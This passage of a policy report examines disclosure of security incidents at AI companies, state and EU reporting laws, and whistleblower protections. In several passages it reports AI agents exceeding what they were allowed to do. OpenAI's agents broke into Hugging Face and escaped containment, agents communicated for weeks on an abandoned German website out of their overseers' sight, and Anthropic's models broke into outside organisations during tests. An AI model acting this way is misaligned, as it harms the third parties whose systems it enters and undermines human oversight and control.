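The 2023 breach stayed out of the news for about 15 months after executives told the staff. Later cases give some idea of whether OpenAI has become more open. In November 2025, an attacker stole records of OpenAI customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer website. The records included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but not chats, passwords or payment details.

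In the other incidents, all in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing or training entered or misused other people's systems. These were not thefts from OpenAI and are not evidence of how well it protects its weights from spies, but they do show how it behaves when it has something embarrassing to announce.

| Incident | When OpenAI knew | Notice to those affected | How the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
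| The 2023 breach | By April 2023 | Staff meeting in April 2023; the board also informed | New York Times, 4 July 2024 |
| Mixpanel | Mixpanel found the intrusion on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November | OpenAI began notifying users on 26 November | OpenAI, 26 November 2025 |
| Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself | Hugging Face, 16 July 2026; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July |
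| German website | By June 2026, outside researchers suggest | None known | Outside researchers, by 9 September 2026 |

OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack much more openly than the 2023 breach. Its investigators concluded that its models had carried out the attack, and OpenAI announced this a day later. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. OpenAI also let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of the evidence. Nobody has reported that it contacted authorities or shared evidence with outside researchers in 2023.

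But OpenAI had little choice about disclosing either incident. According to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*, Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and blamed an AI agent. Investigators were therefore already looking for the agent's owner. In the Mixpanel case, another company knew about the theft and users needed to watch for fraudulent emails. Neither case shows whether OpenAI would disclose a breach it could keep secret.

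The German website is a better test. Researchers found nearly 20,000 posts there by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the abandoned site for weeks to communicate with one another. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026), who had chaired the hearing with Saunders, wrote that the researchers believed OpenAI had known about the activity by June and had cut off the agents' access. If so, OpenAI fixed the problem without telling anyone outside the company, as it had in 2023. The researchers inferred this from the agents' activity, however, and OpenAI may have noticed unusual traffic without understanding it.

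Blumenthal asked when the company learned that its agents might have used other sites in this way, and why it had not disclosed the incidents. He also wanted:

- a list of every case in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised
- an explanation of how the company had overlooked thousands of public messages
- an answer on whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, since the New York Times had reported that they received data for only one week
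- the date on which the board's Safety and Security Committee heard about the breaches

These questions are more useful than the ones five senators sent in July 2024 about procedures and plans, because investigators can check dates and lists. Blumenthal cited an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" at the company. The employee was anonymous, but a complete list of incidents would show whether the remark was true.

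Anthropic's record is similarly mixed. It acknowledged the Claude Code leak the day it happened, by which time thousands of people already had the code. The public learned about the open data store from Fortune and about the unauthorised use of Mythos from Bloomberg. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. It may have found those cases only because OpenAI's example prompted it to search its records, or it may have known about some of them earlier and decided to disclose them once a rival had received the worst of the publicity.

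### Whether a state has stolen a closed model

The lack of a confirmed case doesn't show that no state has stolen weights, partly because other cases took more than a year to become public. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, almost 22 months after his first upload, and the 2023 breach took at least 15 months to surface. A theft that took as long as Ding's to become public could have happened at any time since early 2025 and still be unknown to outsiders. A state service would also try harder than Ding did to hide a theft.

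The agencies' advisory is some evidence against a theft. The NSA and the FBI are better placed than anyone else to discover one, and their long document about how Chinese companies obtain American AI described companies questioning the models and collecting the answers, not stealing files. But the document was about distillation, and the agencies may have kept quiet about a theft to protect a source, especially if they had learned of it by spying on the thief.

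Alibaba probably did not have the weights of Claude's Opus models in the summer of 2026. With them, it could have run the models on its own machines and would hardly have needed thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. But a Chinese intelligence service might have had the weights without giving them to Alibaba, since a company that used them openly would expose the operation. Even a company with the weights might have had reason to query Claude, because running a large model 151 million times takes many chips, which Chinese companies are short of, and the queries ran on Anthropic's chips.

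Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" both companies had Chinese spies among their staff, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He described the vetting of employees at AI companies as minimal, though OpenAI states in its published framework that it screens employees and contractors. Coxon may have known how little the companies checked in practice, but a researcher would not normally see counter-intelligence files, and NDTV reports no evidence for his number.

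David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if "some random Discord online forum" could reach Mythos, China already had. His argument makes sense about access, because thousands of people at the 40 approved organisations could probably use Mythos, and a state could recruit or hack one of them more easily than a chat group could. The argument does not extend to the model's weights, because a spy with a borrowed login would still have to get past Anthropic's two-party approval and its limits on outgoing data to copy them.

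## 2025 and 2026: what must be reported, and which employees are protected

None of the new American AI safety laws would require OpenAI to report a breach today if the hacker copied internal discussions but took no model weights or customer data. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law since 2025, and all three cover the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. Employees have gained more than the public has. A safety researcher who warned OpenAI's leaders about weak security would now have some protection against dismissal, but could still lose it if accused of leaking.

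### The 2023 breach under current law

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and is usually called SB 53. It gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or altering or exfiltrating them, if this results in death or bodily injury
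- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

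The 2023 breach fits none of these. According to the Times, the hacker took discussions, and nobody has reported an injury or a misbehaving model. Even if a Chinese intelligence officer had copied the entire forum, the breach would not qualify, because the definition does not cover algorithmic insights.

Even if SB 53 had been in force in early 2023, it would not have applied to OpenAI. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that. It is therefore more useful to ask how the law would apply to the same theft at OpenAI today.

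New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident almost word for word as California does. It allows only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

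Illinois followed on 6 July, when its governor signed SB 315, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition and also sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, which go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

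Unlike the other two, SB 315 requires outside audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to do so. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the company, and is paid regardless of the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

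An audit would probably reveal a theft like the one in 2023 only by accident. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework, which must cover the protection of unreleased weights but need not cover staff discussions. SB 315 also sets no minimum level of security, so a company that promises little can pass. For example, OpenAI's published framework doesn't name any class of attacker it aims to stop, so an auditor could hardly find that the company had failed to stop one. Still, the audits would give outsiders their first legally required check on whether companies have put the measures they describe in place.

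In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep them adequately secure and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, so GPT-4 would probably have qualified. But copying a discussion forum does not count as a serious incident, because the incident has to lead to a listed harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure.

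A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how developers can meet these duties. Each signatory has to specify which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. OpenAI may therefore have given the AI Office a more precise answer than it has given the public. Signatories also have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models. A break-in to a messaging system would probably not count, because the model would have played no part in it.

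| Law | Applies from | Deadline and recipient for incidents it covers | Does it cover a theft of staff messages? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; Office of Emergency Services | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; an office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 72 hours; emergency management agency and attorney general | No |
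| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm; AI Office | Probably not |
| EU data protection law | May 2018 | 72 hours; a national data protection authority | Possibly, because of the employees' personal data |

The last row applies because OpenAI now has staff in Europe, whose messages contain personal data. If a theft put those employees at risk, the company would have to notify a privacy regulator, which might take no interest in the training methods the thief had also copied. Publicly traded companies, such as Google's parent, would also have to consider the SEC's four-day rule, which covers stolen trade secrets if the loss would matter to investors.

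### A theft of weights that has hurt nobody yet

If a thief instead copied the complete weights of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI itself rates as Critical for hacking, and the company found out the next morning, none of the three state laws would require it to report the theft until someone died or was injured as a result.

By then the report would be too late to prevent the first harm, and it might never come. The deadline depends on OpenAI discovering or reasonably believing that an incident has occurred. OpenAI cannot monitor a stolen copy, so if the model later helped somebody make a weapon that killed people, the company might be unable to connect the deaths to its model.

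The laws also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Read literally, the rule excludes a theft of weights that has not yet led to an injury, however dangerous the thief. A court might read it more broadly, since SB 53 requires courts to interpret the law liberally.

This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for such laws. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments need to know about critical incidents so they can intervene before the incidents become catastrophes. For stolen weights, the best time to intervene is before anyone has used them.

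New York's legislature had approved a better definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE bill, covered the theft or accidental release of model weights, and unauthorised access to them, even if no one was injured. Such an incident was reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties and damage of at least $1 billion. The theft of Astra would probably have met this test, but a theft of GPT-4 in 2023 might not have, because few people thought that model could do so much damage.

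The final law dropped that definition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that took much of its text from California's. It kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted the requirement of death or injury. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

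Europe's code of practice covers this case much better, because its examples of a serious cybersecurity breach include the exfiltration of model weights. OpenAI would probably have to report such a theft to the AI Office in Brussels within five days, even though it could legally keep it from California. But the code is voluntary, and the AI Act's own definition still depends on harm, so a company could argue that it didn't have to report the theft.

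American law limits what a company can say after a theft. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that knew its access controls had failed could keep quiet, but it would take a legal risk by telling the public that they worked. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company it applies to.

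### Whether the law protects a memo to the board

When Aschenbrenner sent the security memo to directors in 2023, California already protected employees who reported suspected violations of the law to a manager or the authorities. Weak security for trade secrets broke no obvious law, so this protection probably did not cover the memo.

More rules now apply, each with its own conditions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces SB 53's employment provisions. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is a bill that Congress has not passed.

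| Law | Which workers | What they report | Whom they can tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial public danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety rules | The attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
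| SB 315 | The same group | The same danger, or a violation of SB 315 | The same recipients, with Illinois's attorney general, plus the state's emergency management agency |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees and contractors, past or present | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | The employer or the authorities; in some cases the public |
| Federal bill | Employees and contractors, past or present | A security lapse that could let someone acquire a leading AI system, or certain other dangers and violations | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or someone else working there with power to act |

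Aschenbrenner would probably count as a covered employee under SB 53. His job was to find ways to control very capable AI, and loss of control is one of the four kinds of critical incident. An engineer who maintains the company's payment system would not count, even if he discovered that anyone could copy the weights.

Security staff have a stronger claim to protection under SB 53 than its reporting rules suggest. The law's employment provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include thefts of model weights that cause damage to or loss of property. A fall in the company's share value does not count as lost property. The broader definition extends protection to employees whose job is to prevent such thefts, but it creates no duty to report the thefts to the state.

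Protection depends just as much on what the employee reports. In 2023, Aschenbrenner would have struggled to show a specific and substantial danger, because he was not very worried about the weights of GPT-4. The prospect of China catching up is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 either. An employee would have an easier case if the model could give expert help with a biological weapon, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes dangers arising from a model's *storage*. Astra's hacking ability fits the definition less well, because the law counts cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a spy agency would probably supervise a stolen model closely.

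Reporting a violation avoids this problem because the employee does not have to prove danger. Large developers must publish and follow their practices for securing unreleased weights. If OpenAI promised that only a few people could access the weights and an employee discovered that hundreds could, the employee could report the violation. Saunders described roughly that gap in his testimony about GPT-4. An employee outside the covered group could make the same report under California's older whistleblower law, because SB 53 makes breaking such a promise a violation of state law.

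But an employee who writes a memo arguing that the company's rules are too weak is not reporting a violation, and Aschenbrenner's complaint sounds closer to that kind of argument. SB 53 therefore protects employees better when their employer's framework contains detailed promises, because a vague framework leaves them fewer violations to report.

It is also unclear whether reports to a single outside director are protected, because directors normally act together and one alone may not have authority over an employee. Aschenbrenner had also given the memo to a couple of senior managers, which would be easier to defend because managers clearly have that authority. SB 53 offers another route to the board. Large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.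 A director accused in a report does not receive it.

Under this system the board would have heard about the security problem within about three months, and nobody could have disciplined the author for bypassing a manager. Three months is a long time if an intruder still has access, but an employee can also go to the attorney general immediately.

Illinois has copied most of these protections in SB 315, but employees have no right to sue under the act. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. The act exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but Section 30 covers a different subject and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. This drafting mistake might affect the reports' confidentiality.

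New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

The EU directive is a better fit for the subject of a memo like Aschenbrenner's. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity, so badly protected weights could break the law, and the directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. But it works through the national laws of EU countries and would probably not help a researcher working in San Francisco.

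The federal bill would fit best. It would protect people who report "any failure or lapse in security" that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, and it explicitly mentions foreign entities. They would not have to show a catastrophe or a broken rule. The bill also covers reports to anyone working for the employer who the employee reasonably believes can deal with the problem, which includes a director more clearly than SB 53's wording does. But its definition refers to AI systems, so a warning that spies could take training methods might not be covered.

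Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged the chairman of the committee handling the bill to support it. The bill was still in that committee in June 2026, and Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no action after the day it was introduced. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

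### Challenging a dismissal for leaking

Even if a memo is clearly protected, a company can still dismiss its author for another reason. OpenAI's charge against Aschenbrenner concerned the preparedness document, which he had sent to outside researchers. None of the laws above lists such researchers as ordinary recipients. The company could therefore concede in court that the memo was protected and argue that it dismissed him over the preparedness document.

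Under SB 53, a dismissed employee must first show that retaliation for the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", meaning roughly that it is highly probable, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

The second step puts a heavy burden on the employer. In a case like Aschenbrenner's, OpenAI would want to produce a written confidentiality rule, evidence that he knew it, the passage that broke it, and records of other people it had dismissed for similar leaks. The dismissal of Pavel Izmailov on a similar charge might help, depending on what Izmailov had shared. If colleagues had regularly sent comparable documents to outsiders without punishment, as Aschenbrenner says, the company would have trouble meeting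 that burden.

His strongest evidence would be the remark he attributes to OpenAI, that the earlier warning had decided the penalty. If a judge believed that someone with authority said this, OpenAI would find it very hard to prove that it would have dismissed him without the warning. But he would first have to persuade the judge that the remark was made, and OpenAI holds most of the records. The judge would also have to decide whether sending the memo to directors was protected.

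The word "independent" could cause further argument. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI found the preparedness document while searching his files, after it had begun to question him. A company that searches an employee's account because he complained will often find a broken rule that nobody would otherwise have discovered. SB 53 does not specify whether a reason found this way counts as independent.

An employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the employer's conduct would scare other staff out of speaking up. The order cannot stop the company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct, so an allegation of leaking is useful to an employer at this stage too.

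The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could face the same difficulty. SB 53 was in force by then, and their work may well make them covered employees. But one of them says OpenAI objected to his contacts with METR, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to METR. A claim under SB 53 would have to rest on something they had told a manager or the authorities, and OpenAI would respond with its accusation of a leak.

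The federal bill would use a similar two-step test and add stronger remedies. An employee who won would get the job back with double the lost pay, and no employee could sign away the right to go to court. The EU directive makes retaliation easier still to prove. Once a worker shows that he made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, a court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its actions.

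### The argument over wider reporting

The strongest reason to require more reporting is that one agency could then examine break-ins at several companies together. If three AI companies had each reported a similar intrusion in 2023, investigators could have compared the tools and network addresses and noticed a campaign that no company could detect alone. A duty to report would also have taken the decision about disclosure away from executives who had reasons to keep the news quiet.

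If a reporting rule had covered the 2023 breach, somebody in government would have known about it before Altman described OpenAI's security to the Senate on 16 May. Executives told the staff in April, so even California's relatively long deadline of 15 days would have passed by 15 May. The senators themselves would not necessarily have known about the report.

The most common objection to mandatory reporting is that a notice helps attackers, which was also an argument for OpenAI's silence in 2023. California's legislature accepted part of this argument, writing in SB 53 that incident reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if they became public. Early notices can also be wrong. Within two months, Microsoft had to revise its first account of the theft of its executives' emails, and a company that must report within 72 hours will know even less.

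Confidential reporting deals with most of this. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and companies may correct a report later. The reports need only contain a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use of a model. A spy who broke into the agency would learn much less from them than from the company's own investigation files. Fuller reports would help investigators more but would also do more damage if stolen.

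Other objections apply even to confidential reports. AI companies face constant attempts to trick their staff, and an agency that received a notice about each one would soon stop reading the notices. A rule could avoid this by covering only confirmed copying of weights or restricted research. A duty to report only what companies discover also gives them a reason not to look too hard, which is an argument for requiring good logs and outside audits along with the reports.

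A more practical complaint is that a developer dealing with a live intrusion might have to file reports in three states and Brussels, with different deadlines. All three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard instead, although Illinois also requires that standard to include audits. So far, the federal government has put more effort into restraining the states than into setting such a standard. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, a White House order aimed to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

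Confidential reports do little for public accountability. The states will publish only anonymised totals. California's first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that. So few companies train frontier models that readers could easily guess which one had suffered a reported theft, which gives officials a reason to leave out the details. A law could instead require the company to publish an account once it had finished its repairs, perhaps six months later. OpenAI published an account of the March 2023 ChatGPT bug within days.

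Confidential reports also have to reach someone who can use them. An emergency management agency and a financial regulator do not normally investigate foreign spies, and the state laws allow but do not require them to pass reports to the federal government.
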